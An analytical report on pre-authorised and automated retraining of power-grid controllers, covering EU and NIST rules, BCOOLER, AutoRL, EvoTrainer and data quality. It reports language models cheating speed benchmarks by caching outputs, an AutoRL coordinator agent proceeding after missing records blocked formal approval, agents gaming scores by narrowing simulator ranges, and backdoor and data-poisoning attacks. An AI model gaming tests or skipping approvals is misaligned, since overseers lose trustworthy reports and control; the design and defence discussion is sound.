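The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act's preamble, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but isn't necessary for the system to function. Estmark's controller is a borderline case. It prevents overloads, which seems protective, but Estmark could argue that separate relays protect the lines and that the controller mainly saves money.

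If the controller is high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The oversight required depends on the risk and the controller's degree of autonomy. The article does not require a person to approve each retrained version, and control-room staff who can reverse any switching action already provide part of the required oversight.

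Article 43(4) deals with retraining more directly. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it enters service, and must undergo a new one if it is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A retraining specification could supply much of that description. A controller that stays fixed for a week at a time might not count as one that "continues to learn", but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned at the first assessment.

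This resembles the FDA model, except that for critical infrastructure the Act generally lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. If Estmark built its own controller, it could write the specification, assess it and then operate under it. European law therefore accepts approval in advance but provides less independent scrutiny than the FDA model at the time of approval, when scrutiny matters most.

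These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. No operator has yet had to defend a list of predetermined changes under them.

### Guidance on agents and infrastructure

In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI, the first national guidance specifically for AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance and decide where a person must approve its actions, much as a retraining specification does. But the framework covers agents within a single organisation, while Estmark's switching also changes flows on neighbouring grids. If a neighbour retrains its own controller every week, both companies could stay within their specifications while their controllers work against each other. Estmark could restrict switching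 near the border or notify the neighbour before each release, but the two companies would have to agree on this themselves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance that is closer to Estmark's problem. The concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a planned addition to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, intended to address predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. Its examples include a plant-monitoring system that people monitor for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity" and an optimisation system that degrades gracefully while alerting supervisors. Both ideas would fit well in a specification's stop conditions. NIST's web page *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (April 2026) offers the concept note and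 invites people to join the discussion. At that point NIST had not issued a draft profile, so operators had no detailed requirements to adopt.

### Limits that the software cannot move

Research systems already divide this kind of work between people and agents, though not for power grids. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that retrains language models. People first set up the task, data, benchmark and computers. The agent then analyses each result, writes new diagnostic tools, searches for ideas and proposes the next change. It drafts each training run, but a person approves the launch. When a run ends, the agent recommends which version to promote or drop, and a person confirms.

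Chen and colleagues thus kept a person at the step most like release, even though a bad version in their experiments would not have cut off anyone's electricity. Estmark's specification removes the person from that step. It could also replace approval of each training run with a spending limit, since cost is one of the main reasons for that check.

EvoTrainer also shows that a fixed specification can prevent useful changes. On software-repair tasks, the agent's reward included small bonuses for searching the code before editing it and for running tests afterwards. Equal bonuses of 0.1 produced too many tied scores to learn from, so the agent raised the bonus for running tests to 0.15. Estmark's pipeline could not make this kind of change because its penalty weights are fixed. The EvoTrainer researchers did, however, freeze the evaluation procedure for these tasks, so the agent could not improve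 its results by rewriting the test. On 77 held-out problems, the agent's final version passed 38.2% of valid attempts, compared with 33.8% for the best version that human engineers had designed. The result comes from a single random seed, so the gap may be partly luck.

Buildings are closer to infrastructure than language models are. Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026), in *AutoEnergyDesign*, had Claude models design an office building's energy system, choosing and sizing equipment such as solar panels, boilers and batteries. They did not retrain a controller, but their acceptance rule is a simple example of a decision that people make once. If xₖ is the design in experiment k, x*ₖ the best design so far, and C the cost over 25 years, then

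x*ₖ = xₖ if xₖ is valid and C(xₖ) < C(x*ₖ₋₁); otherwise x*ₖ = x*ₖ₋₁.

A valid design has to meet the building's entire demand. A script, not the language model, checks each proposal against the permitted ranges before simulation and blocks any that fall outside them. After the simulation, another script compares the costs and restores the old design if the new one is no better. The scripts do not use any justification the model writes in its notes.

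The rule works well there because the simulated year never changes, so old and new scores are comparable. Estmark's conditions change every week, so it would have to rerun the current controller on the same test days as the candidate. A score from last month might reflect that month's weather.

Buonanno and colleagues protected other parts of their system less firmly. They told the model not to read or alter the simulator, the cost figures or the checking scripts, but it could have done so because they had switched off permission prompts. They describe these rules as "a convention rather than a sandbox" and relied on checking the records afterwards. That is reasonable for a design study, where breaking a rule only wastes an experiment. At Estmark, the candidate might have been running the grid for days before anyone read the records.

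The same paper describes an earlier system in which language models wrote code for graphics processors and often cheated, for example by storing outputs or hiding computation from the software that measured speed. Telling the retraining agent not to touch the pass mark is therefore weak protection. Estmark should keep the hidden test days and pass marks on a machine that the agent has no permission to change. It should also give the ability to release controllers to a separate program, which would need no language model. This program would check the test result, the file's fingerprint, the expiry date and the stop conditions, then release or refuse the candidate.

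### When something unforeseen happens

Critics of specifications argue that the case that matters will be one nobody wrote down. Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to foresee every case as long as the pipeline stops for anything unfamiliar. This works for the battery, which nobody had planned for in any detail, because it appeared in the connection register as a new type of equipment. But the pipeline can stop only if the unfamiliar thing shows up in something it checks.

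Unusual combinations are harder to catch. Suppose Estmark tracks ten quantities, such as demand and sunshine in different areas, and sorts each into low, medium or high. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Two years of data contain 210,240 five-minute steps, but most steps resemble the one before, so many combinations will never have occurred. Every reading could be inside its approved range while the grid as a whole was in a state that was missing from the controller's training.

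Estmark could add a check that measures how far the present state is from the nearest one in the training data, and stops the pipeline when that distance exceeds a threshold. Estmark would have to choose the threshold. If the check wrongly flagged one ordinary step in 1,000, it would stop the pipeline about twice a week. If Estmark loosened it to one in 50,000, false stops would come about twice a year, but the check would also miss more of the states that should cause a stop.

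An error shared by the simulator and the tests, like the one in the German grid study, may not show up in the test results. Estmark's comparison of simulated flows with those measured on the real grid is meant to catch such errors. It might still miss an error that stays small in ordinary weeks and becomes serious only when a major line is out. The stop condition based on staff reversing the controller's actions also helps, because an experienced person may notice something odd that no engineer thought to measure.

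The specification should also state how to respond to each stop condition, because there may be nobody available at night who can work it out. If the pipeline only stops releasing candidates, the old controller continues to run a grid that may have just changed in an important way. For the battery, that is probably acceptable for a few days, especially if engineers knew the connection date. After the sudden loss of a major line, Estmark may need to switch the controller off and pay generators instead.

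The same objection applies to case-by-case review, since an engineer who compares two controllers on last week's data sees only the conditions that occurred that week. But she can become suspicious even when no rule requires it, which is most useful when the grid is changing in unfamiliar ways. The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest for frequent, similar changes, such as adding another solar farm, and weakest for the first update after a new kind of equipment arrives.

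The limits also have to hold up in daily use. A narrow specification will often stop updates, and the staff whose work is interrupted will want to widen it. Some widening will be justified, because engineers will learn which limits were too cautious. But at Estmark the people asking for wider limits may work down the corridor from the person who approves them, whereas a device manufacturer generally has to go back to FDA.

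## The case for letting software run the whole retraining loop

When a 100-megawatt battery connected to Estmark's grid, the pre-authorised pipeline stopped and left the problem to engineers. On the most permissive view, it should have continued. A retraining agent could read the battery's entry in the connection register, build a battery model for the simulator, select the recorded days when storage would have mattered, train and test a candidate controller, and deploy it. People would still write the retraining specification, but it would permit many more kinds of change.

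The argument starts with drift, because a controller's training data gets older while the controller is in service. Suppose each controller enters service D days after its training data ends and is replaced T days later. Its newest data is then D days old at the start of service and D + T days old at the end, for an average of D + T/2. With weekly retraining and a careful review that lasts until Wednesday, D is about 2.5 and the average is 6 days. If software retrained and released a controller every day, with D at half a day, the average would be 1 day. Three of the five days saved come from retraining more often and two from dropping the review. In practice the two changes go together, because a 16-hour review every day would be full-time work for about three people.

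Software can also examine far more evidence than an engineer can. Estmark's 400 hidden test days contain 115,200 five-minute steps, and an engineer who spent five minutes on each would need 9,600 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. At 10 milliseconds per calculation, a program could run the old and new controllers through all of them in about 40 minutes. It would also apply the same test every time, whereas two engineers may disagree about the same candidate, and one engineer may be less strict just before a holiday. However, a mistake in the test would recur in every release, and would affect all 40 controllers if they share the test.

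Whether frequent small updates are safer than rare large ones depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 passes the tests but would cause serious trouble. Weekly releases would put about 0.5 such controllers into service a year, and daily releases about 3.7. Each would run for a week under the weekly schedule and a day under the daily one, so the grid would spend between three and four days a year under a bad controller either way. The two schedules would waste about the same amount of money, because those losses build up over time. But if a bad controller triggers a blackout within hours, daily releases would cause about seven times as many blackouts, unless small updates are less likely to go wrong. They may well be, since one more day of data usually changes little, but the share of bad candidates would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 700 for daily releases to match weekly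 ones.

### BCOOLER, a controller that retrained every day

The closest working precedent is BCOOLER, an air-conditioning controller that DeepMind and Google built and tested with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool a building's air. One served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

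Every five minutes BCOOLER took in 50 measurements and chose settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings and used ten neural networks to predict what each would do over the next 15 minutes. The networks predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that the building managers wanted to keep within limits. For a quantity with an upper limit u, a combination survived only if

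μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α was 1. The more the networks disagreed, the further a combination had to stay from the limit. BCOOLER usually chose the survivor with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising option that the networks were less sure about, which gave the next round of training something new to learn from.

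Each day the networks retrained on all the data collected so far from BCOOLER's own decisions. Luo and colleagues left out the data from the plant's old rule-based controller, which was roughly ten times as large. That controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks could not learn from its data what some of those settings did.

The plants drifted. Chillers lost efficiency as dirt and scale built up and recovered at once when cleaned, and temperature sensors slowly went out of calibration. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, and the limit for water in that pipe was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F water in the pipe.

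Daily retraining might not have handled the repair as well. Once a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47°F would produce 47°F water. The plant recorded just under 300 examples a day, and BCOOLER controlled it on alternate days, so after three months one new day would make up only about 2% of its training data. This is an inference, not a measured result, but it suggests that software can retrain every day and still adapt slowly to a sudden change.

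To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch so that neither controller's decisions would affect the other's result. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the managers' limits about as often as Trane's controller did. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trials, so the savings at an average plant might be larger.

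At one site, the savings grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. They did not have time to compare different versions of BCOOLER side by side, so the trials cannot show how much of the saving came from daily retraining.

### What people still did

People did much of the work around BCOOLER's daily loop. The researchers worked with Trane and the building managers to write 59 limits on the settings, in addition to the 24 on predicted results. The managers had never had to state such rules exactly. Some of the limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action until engineers relaxed them. People also found stuck sensors and mismatched units in the data, chose the 50 measurements from 176, and wrote a separate rule for how many chillers to run.

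Their most important contribution was probably to validation. Early networks predicted well without using the settings at all, because past settings had hardly varied. Such networks would have been useless for choosing settings, but ordinary prediction error could not reveal the fault. The researchers therefore wrote down a few dozen relationships that experts expected, such as the energy wasted by running too many chillers at low load, and used software to generate tests from them. There were soon too many tests to read one by one, so the researchers combined the results into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

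This supports the claim that software can examine more than a reviewer can, although people who understood chillers set the standard the software applied. It is unclear from the paper whether anyone looked at the score before each daily update or only before larger changes.

BCOOLER also had good safeguards. The building management system checked each action and could alter it before it reached the equipment. Control went back to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or failed to produce an action. Either the researchers or Trane could switch it off, but only Trane could switch it back on. This arrangement looks more like approval in advance than software running the whole loop, and Luo and colleagues do not argue for unattended retraining of safety-critical plant.

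### Jiangsu and the other deployed controllers

A provincial company of State Grid, China's main grid operator, has tried reinforcement learning on a system closer to Estmark's. In Jiangsu, engineers installed a prototype in the control centre, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. It regulated voltages and reduced transmission losses while keeping lines within their thermal limits. The developers trained it offline first and then periodically online. The Jiangsu project is a precedent for repeated training on a real grid, but it is weak evidence for unattended release, because a training schedule does not show who accepted each new version.

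Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, list other publicly known deployments, including a tuner on four gas turbines, cooling systems at Google and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, a commercial building in Northern Europe, and DeepThermal, which adjusts combustion at four Chinese coal plants. The review covers the initial training of these systems in much more detail than retraining. DeepThermal learned entirely from one to two years of plant records, and its experiments lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, which is too short to reveal much about drift. Engineers trained the Northern European building's controller in a simulation of the building calibrated against real energy data.

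Two years after the BCOOLER paper, Su and colleagues described real deployments as "low-risk, small-scale systems". They advise against using safe reinforcement learning (methods that build safety limits into the learning) for core grid dispatch, because it may occasionally break a limit and older methods based on explicit models give firmer assurance. If a single controller is unsuitable for that work, an unattended pipeline that keeps replacing the controller is unlikely to be suitable either.

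Supporters of automation have one useful argument here, which is that some safety methods stop working well on a changing grid unless somebody frequently redesigns or recalibrates them. The specification can also become outdated. The 33,661 permitted layouts on Estmark's list were safe for the grid that engineers checked, but a new power station could make some of them unsafe. Either people must keep revising the hard limits, or software must be able to change the limits that are supposed to contain it.

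### How AutoRL supervises a training run

BCOOLER followed the same routine every day, whereas a retraining agent can decide what to change. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such agents, though it covers the training of language models, not infrastructure controllers. People supply the starting model, training data, objective, computing budget and permitted tools. Eight language-model agents then supervise the training run as it proceeds.

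Four of the agents monitor training. One checks its numerical health, another reads sample answers and the rewards they earned, a third follows test scores, and the last looks for crashes and slow progress. If none of them reports a problem, training continues. A fault or a stalled score starts a discussion among three more agents, which all receive the same frozen set of evidence and write separate diagnoses before seeing each other's. One concentrates on adjusting existing settings, one on new methods, and one on finding errors.

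The three agents then criticise, combine or withdraw their proposals over at most five rounds. They can run checks that take little compute on copies of the code and stored training examples, without disturbing the live run. Each agent ranks the m surviving proposals, giving m points to the first, m − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1. The two proposals with the most points go to a vote, but a failed check blocks a proposal regardless of its support. The agents may also recommend making no change.

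The eighth agent is the coordinator. It can approve, postpone or reject the recommendation, or ask for more evidence. It applies some changes while training continues. For others, it stops the run, has the code edited, and resumes from a saved version. It then confirms that the change took effect, compares results from before and after it, and reverses the change if performance gets worse.

In one discussion, an agent proposed removing the penalty for answers that ran past the length limit. The error-finding agent traced the code and found that, if one lookup failed, the change would also remove the penalty for repetition. Another agent rewrote the change. When the researchers later tested both versions on invented cases, a repetitive answer scored 1.0 under the first version and the correct 0.3 under the second.

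More worryingly, missing records in the same episode blocked formal approval of the corrected change, so the coordinating agent reviewed the change directly and went ahead. No harm came of it, but on a power grid a missing record should stop a release however good the change looks. This is another reason for Estmark to give control of releases to a separate program with no discretion.

### How good the agents were at the work

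In the main comparison, AutoRL supervised a small language model learning to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 41.6%, compared with 32.1% when a general-purpose coding agent supervised the same training and 31.3% with fixed settings. The fixed-settings run had half as many evaluations, and so fewer chances of a lucky peak, but its accuracy was also lower at the last point both runs reached (30.3%, compared with 37.9% for AutoRL).

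A second test began with a faulty program for grading the model's answers, which is roughly like training a controller on a bad sensor. The agents repaired the grader four times and tightened a limit on how much training could change the model. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2%, while a run with the original settings fell to 56.1%. In a third test, a model learning to write software trained for 14.7 days and recovered from 11 failures, one of them caused by an attempted repair. Its score rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1% and finished at 63.2%.

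The agents did well at supervision and repair but were less successful at inventing methods. During the mathematics run, they made 131 initial proposals, 110 of them about grading or data. Twenty changes reached the live run, and the agents later withdrew four of them. Only three proposals would have changed the learning rule, and none was used. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents can handle unattended supervision and incremental improvements while researchers concentrate on new ideas.

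That limitation may not matter much for Estmark in an ordinary week, when retraining is mostly corrections and small adjustments. But approval in advance already covers most ordinary weeks. The permissive view offers more than advance approval when the battery arrives and somebody has to work out how to model it, and that is closer to the design work for which AutoRL gives little evidence.

Peak accuracy also depended on the language model, falling from 41.6% to 32.9% when the researchers replaced OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The GPT agents had looked into faulty reference answers and grading, while the GLM agents concentrated on training settings and rewards. An operator that switched language models could therefore change which faults its pipeline finds. This weakens the argument from consistency, which is much stronger for a fixed test program than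 for an agent.

Even AutoRL did not run the whole loop. The test procedure stayed fixed, and researchers kept control of the objective, access to extra data and the budget for later stages. The agents improved a model in training but did not release it to the public. In Estmark's terms, the experiments provide a fair amount of evidence on correcting training data and settings, but almost none on letting an agent set validation thresholds or decide on redeployment. EvoTrainer also left the step most like release to a person.

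### Letting a model design its own practice

*From Trainee to Trainer* automates a decision closer to Estmark's simulator configuration. In its method, called LLM-as-Environment-Engineer, the language model in training helps design the exercises for its next round. The exercises are puzzles in which several pieces must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. For each grid size s, from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10, a configuration sets three numbers:

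- rₛ, the share of puzzles with that size;
- hₛ, the share of squares that contain holes;
- wₛ, the share of puzzles in which a piece must wait for another.

That makes 24 numbers in all. In each round, a generator uses them to produce 4,000 puzzles. The model trains on these, then attempts a separate set that never changes. A summary counts its collisions, falls into holes, illegal moves and other errors for each grid size. The model reads this summary along with earlier configurations and their results, general guidance and a description of how training rewards it. It then proposes 24 new numbers, and the software corrects any that break the rules before the next round.

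On test puzzles with three pieces, the final model gave valid solutions 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for a model trained with randomly chosen settings and 14.8% for the untrained model. With five pieces the gain was smaller, 18.7% against 15.1%. All the training puzzles had two pieces, so the benefit carried over to harder problems. The partly trained model also designed better exercises than its original version. The useful redesigns addressed observed failures and kept the settings that already worked.

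Something similar could help Estmark decide how often its simulator should include cold evenings or the loss of two lines. But every setting in the puzzle generator produces a puzzle with a correct answer, whereas a wrong line limit in Estmark's simulator trains the controller for a grid that differs from the real one. The puzzle results therefore support letting software choose training scenarios more strongly than they support letting it change the simulator's physics. None of these tests involved a power grid, a water network or a cooling plant.

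### Does the argument from speed carry over?

People are too slow to approve some of the decisions that a grid needs. Protective relays have to respond to faults within milliseconds, and Su and colleagues say some emergency control must happen within 100 to 300 milliseconds. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested controllers on operating data from the East China Grid, which has 5,686 transmission lines and 579 generators. The controllers took less than 20 milliseconds to decide how power plants should change their output.

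However, only the trained controller acts that fast. A person can spend two days reviewing it before release without slowing its 20-millisecond response. Training the next controller takes much longer, and took hours in the grid-switching study that used a language model. The need for instant control therefore doesn't justify approving retraining without time for review.

Supporters need a different argument about speed, based on how fast the grid changes. Estmark's solar capacity grows by about 60 megawatts a month, so it grows on average by 4 megawatts, or about 0.2% of the total, during a two-day delay. New capacity arrives in larger steps, but engineers know the dates in advance. Sensor drift and equipment ageing are usually slow too. For changes like these, a two-day review does little harm.

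At the other extreme, a major line may fail without warning. Estmark then needs a response within minutes, but even fully automatic retraining would take hours. Only the existing controller, its run-time protection or the control room can help at first.

In some cases between these extremes, unattended retraining could save valuable time. Suppose a storm brings down several lines on Friday evening and repairs will take ten days. A pipeline could have a candidate ready by early Saturday, but the usual reviewers might not finish until Wednesday. If the control room's manual methods cost €200,000 a day more than a good controller, those four days cost €800,000. That would easily pay for engineers on call at the weekend, and a shortened review could cut the delay to several hours. The automatic tests would also provide the least evidence in a case like this, where a quick release is worth most,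 because the storm-damaged grid probably appears on few, if any, of the hidden test days.

Estmark could train controllers for likely outages in advance, review them during working hours, and keep them ready. Choosing between approved controllers on Friday night would take minutes, and software could reasonably do it. But a grid with 300 lines has 44,850 possible pairs of failed lines and about 4.5 million sets of three. Estmark could prepare for the most likely or most dangerous of these, but for the rest it would still have to choose between expensive manual operation and a controller that nobody had reviewed.

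## Can software choose training data and simulator settings soundly?

As the German grid study showed, tests cannot reveal an error they share with the training. Estmark's hidden test days come from the same archive as its training data, and the tests run in the same simulator, so an error in the archive or the simulator can pass unnoticed. Before operators let software release controllers, they need to know how well it chooses training data and simulator settings.

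### Data that the controller helped to produce

A controller changes how the plant runs, and records from the plant become training data for the next controller. Suppose one of Estmark's lines used to spend 300 hours a year above 95% of its limit. The controller learns to relieve it within minutes by splitting a nearby substation, and the total falls to 10 hours. A retraining agent that picked training days by how often each line exceeded 95% of its limit would now leave out most of the days when this line needs relief. The next controller would get little practice at the substation split that had kept the line safe.

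The records also contain little about actions that the controller never takes. BCOOLER reduced this problem by occasionally trying an option whose outcome it could predict with less certainty. That is tolerable when controlling a chilled-water system, but a grid operator would find it hard to justify an experimental switching action on a heavily loaded line.

Staff interventions can also mislead an agent. If an engineer quickly reverses a poor switching action, the log shows the action followed by an hour without an overload. Unless the log also records the reversal, the agent may credit the controller with the engineer's work.

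Estmark avoids some of this by training in a simulator that uses recorded demand, weather and outages, which the controller hardly affects. The problem affects the check on the simulator more, because that check compares simulated flows with measured ones, and measurements exist only for layouts the grid has used. If the controller used 50 of the 33,661 permitted layouts in the past three months, the comparison covers about 0.15% of them. A candidate that tends to choose other layouts depends on simulated flows that nobody has recently compared with the real grid.

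### How emergencies disappear from the data

A storm that put two of Estmark's lines out of service for six hours would supply 72 of the 210,240 time steps in two years of data, or about 0.034%. Training typically minimises an average loss, a number that measures how badly the controller is doing, so the storm counts only in proportion to its share of the data. If ε is that share, L₀ the average loss on ordinary steps and L₁ the average loss on storm steps, training minimises

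(1 − ε)L₀ + εL₁.

When storm steps make up a fraction ε = 72/210,240 of all steps, a change that improves every ordinary step by 1 unit improves the total even if it makes every storm step 2,900 units worse. Optimizing the total can therefore worsen storm performance without anyone having decided that storms are unimportant.

The storm will also drop out of the data two years after it happened, because Estmark's specification uses only the last 24 months of records. Another storm will be just as likely, but a controller that once handled storms well can lose the ability. If retraining starts from the old weights, adjusting them for sunny afternoons also changes how the controller acts on stormy nights, and the new data has no storms to correct the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

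The usual remedy is to keep a permanent store of rare cases and mix them into every round of training. If Estmark raised the storm's share to 5%, the figure of 2,900 would fall to 19. But each storm step would then appear about 150 times as often as an ordinary one, and the controller might learn to handle that particular storm, with those two lines out, rather than storms in general. Simulated variations of the storm would help if the simulator represents them correctly.

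Automatic cleaning can also remove records of emergencies. A collapsing voltage and a broken sensor both produce readings far from normal, and software that discards unusual values may confuse them. Estmark's specification lets the pipeline discard 2% of readings. If the pipeline discarded whole time steps, it could delete about 4,200 of them, or more than 14 days of data, which could be enough to remove every emergency in two years without breaking the rule. Estmark should require the pipeline to ask a person before discarding anything recorded during an outage or an alarm.

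E&E News' *Wanted* describes a report on an early round of the grid-control competitions, which found that machine-learning systems eventually failed in some emergencies that people could probably have solved. The finding is old and is weak evidence of how good current controllers are, but it suggests that an operator should make sure the training data still includes such emergencies.

### Records that someone has altered

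Bad training records can make a controller faulty. Records can be bad by accident, such as when a sensor sticks, or because someone altered them on purpose, which is called data poisoning. Some poisoning attacks make the controller worse in general. Others install a back door, so that the controller behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its measurements and then acts badly.

*CS-GBA* (2026) describes a back-door attack on controllers that learn from stored records. The attack altered 5% of the records, compared with 10% in the earlier baseline attack. At Estmark, 5% of two years would be about 36 days of data, so an intruder would need either wide access to the archive or a long time inside the network. Estmark's hidden test days might not reveal the back door, because the pattern that triggers it may not occur on any of them.

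Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, studied a pipeline more like Estmark's, in which a developer periodically updates a learned simulator with records from equipment in service. They altered the recorded outcomes in a small share of the records, keeping the altered records close to the genuine ones. Controllers that planned with the updated simulators performed much worse on a range of simulated control tasks. Neither the screening methods the researchers tested nor a training method designed to resist bad records stopped the attack. In the main experiments the attackers had full knowledge of the model, and nobody had adapted the defences to this attack, so the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

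Checking that records agree with one another is not enough to catch false data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes false records that are consistent with each other and still produce an unstable controller. The paper covers controllers that engineers calculate directly from plant data, without reinforcement learning.

A better defence is to establish where each record came from. Estmark could compute a digital fingerprint of the measurements as they leave each substation, and keep a second copy that the pipeline has no permission to change. A program could then check that the two copies match exactly, without judging whether a reading looks plausible. This would not catch a sensor that was wrong to begin with, so Estmark would also need to compare nearby sensors.

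### The gap between simulator and plant

Let ξ stand for a simulator's parameters, such as line resistances and solar capacity, and let J(c, ξ) be the total reward that controller c can expect in a simulator with those parameters. If J*(c) is the reward it can expect on the real plant, the gap between simulator and plant is

J(c, ξ) − J*(c).

The gap between the simulator and the real plant depends on the controller, so a simulator can be accurate for the old controller but misleading for a new one. Training tends to widen the gap because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. This may partly explain why the heating controller at the ETA Research Factory lost its cost advantage on the real plant.

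Engineers who do not know ξ exactly can train the controller over a range of values, a technique called domain randomisation. They choose a probability distribution p over the parameters, draw a new ξ from it for each practice run, and look for the controller that maximises

E[J(c, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

This is the expected reward averaged over the whole range. A controller that works only when a line's resistance is exactly the recorded value will usually score badly. But the method covers only parameters the simulator already has. Estmark's simulator had no model of a battery, so training on different solar capacities could not have prepared the controller for one.

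### How a narrower range can raise the score

If a retraining agent chooses p, it can make a controller look better by making its practice easier. Suppose flows on one of Estmark's lines could be up to R% of the line's limit above or below the simulator's central estimate, with every error in that range equally likely. The controller protects the line by planning to keep the flow m% below the limit. Each point of margin costs €1,000 a day in payments to generators, and each point of overload costs €10,000 a day. The expected daily cost in thousands of euros is

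m + 10(R − m)²/4R.

This is lowest when m is 0.8R, and the cost is then 0.9R.

If R is 10, training produces a controller with a margin of 8% and an expected cost of €9,000 a day. If the agent narrows the range so that R is 2, the margin falls to 1.6% and the expected cost to €1,800, which makes the score five times better. But if real flows are 6% above the central estimate, the first controller costs €8,000 a day and never overloads the line, while the second overloads it by 4.4% and costs €45,600 a day.

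The expected cost is 0.9R, so an optimiser that could choose R would minimise the cost by shrinking the range to nothing. Estmark can prevent this by testing every candidate over a fixed range that the agent cannot change. Over the original range, the second controller would cost an average of €19,200 a day, more than twice as much as the first. Similarly, the language model in *From Trainee to Trainer* designed its own practice puzzles but was tested on puzzles it could not alter.

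A fixed test doesn't settle how wide the range should be. If the true error never exceeds 2%, the wide range wastes about €6,000 a day. A year in which measured flows stayed within 2% of simulated ones might seem to the agent like good evidence for narrowing the range, but if the line never had to carry the load of a neighbouring line that had failed, the measurements don't cover the conditions that matter most. An engineer might also know that a repair crew replaced part of the line with a different cable and that nobody updated the records.

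### Language models in grid training

Researchers have tested language models on one part of this work, which is choosing or scoring the examples a grid controller learns from. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called ACE and tested it on three competition grids in Grid2Op. When a stored action had earned a poor reward, a language model proposed a different action and the simulator calculated what would have followed. Later in training, the language model also raised or lowered the rewards for actions that seemed important over a whole run.

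On a grid with 36 substations, the best ACE controller had a survival rate of 92.9%, compared with 78.3% for a baseline built on the competition's winning entry. The survival rate reflects how long the controller kept the grid from collapsing. On a harder grid with 118 substations, the rates were 54.3% and 33.7%. Language models did badly when they ran the grid themselves. GPT-4 had a survival rate of 41.7% on the smaller grid and took almost an hour to finish the tests, which controllers trained with ACE finished in less than a minute.

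ACE needed few corrections, only 287 in the best run on the smaller grid. When Wan and colleagues varied the number, about 275 corrected examples worked better than 83 or 510. They also tested the language model's two functions separately. Survival was 84.7% with only the corrected actions and 71.4% with only the adjusted rewards, which is worse than the baseline. The comparison is not quite fair because the baseline had more than twice as much training, but it suggests that a language model's assessment of an action is less useful than an alternative action that a simulator can check.

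*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* adds a separate estimate of safety cost to ACE. At regular intervals during training, the language model makes up to three attempts to improve each stored switching action that earned a poor reward. The simulator computes the result, and the new example is stored alongside the original. Training runs take about 35 hours, so Estmark would have to start on Saturday evening to have a candidate by 06:00 on Monday. ACE added only 14 minutes to a run of about six hours because its controller needed less practice.

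The table compares the result with three alternatives. The physics-based rule also suggested better actions, but it found them by trying a few plausible ones in the simulator, without a language model.

| Training method | Time with an overload, 36 substations | Steps survived, 36 substations | Time with an overload, 118 substations | Steps survived, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 2.49% | 518 | 1.03% | 92 |
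| Physics-based rule | 0.45% | 514 | 0.94% | 69 |
| ACE | 1.38% | 619 | 0.85% | 190 |
| Language model with safety costs | 0.82% | 1,028 | 0.42% | 357 |

The physics-based rule produced the fewest overloads on the smaller grid, so a language model is not always the best source of corrections. But the rule's runs ended sooner, so the percentages cover different periods of operation. The survival figure of 1,028 steps should also be treated with caution, because it exceeds the 864-step tests the paper describes for that grid. On the larger grid, even the best controller lasted only about 30 hours on average.

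The controller in this experiment could also have forgotten what it learned early on. Training ran for 10,000 steps, but the store could hold only 5,000. If the store discarded the oldest examples first, as is usual, the controller finished training without access to its experience from the first half, including any emergency that occurred only then.

Tu and colleagues measured the effect of having experts correct a language model's scores. Their controller sets generators to meet demand at low cost without breaking the grid's limits, a problem called optimal power flow. The system called in an expert when violations were severe or repeated, when scores stayed low, or when a score did not match the physical result. The expert could replace the score or rewrite the scoring instructions. These corrections mattered because the language model sometimes underestimated how serious a violation was.

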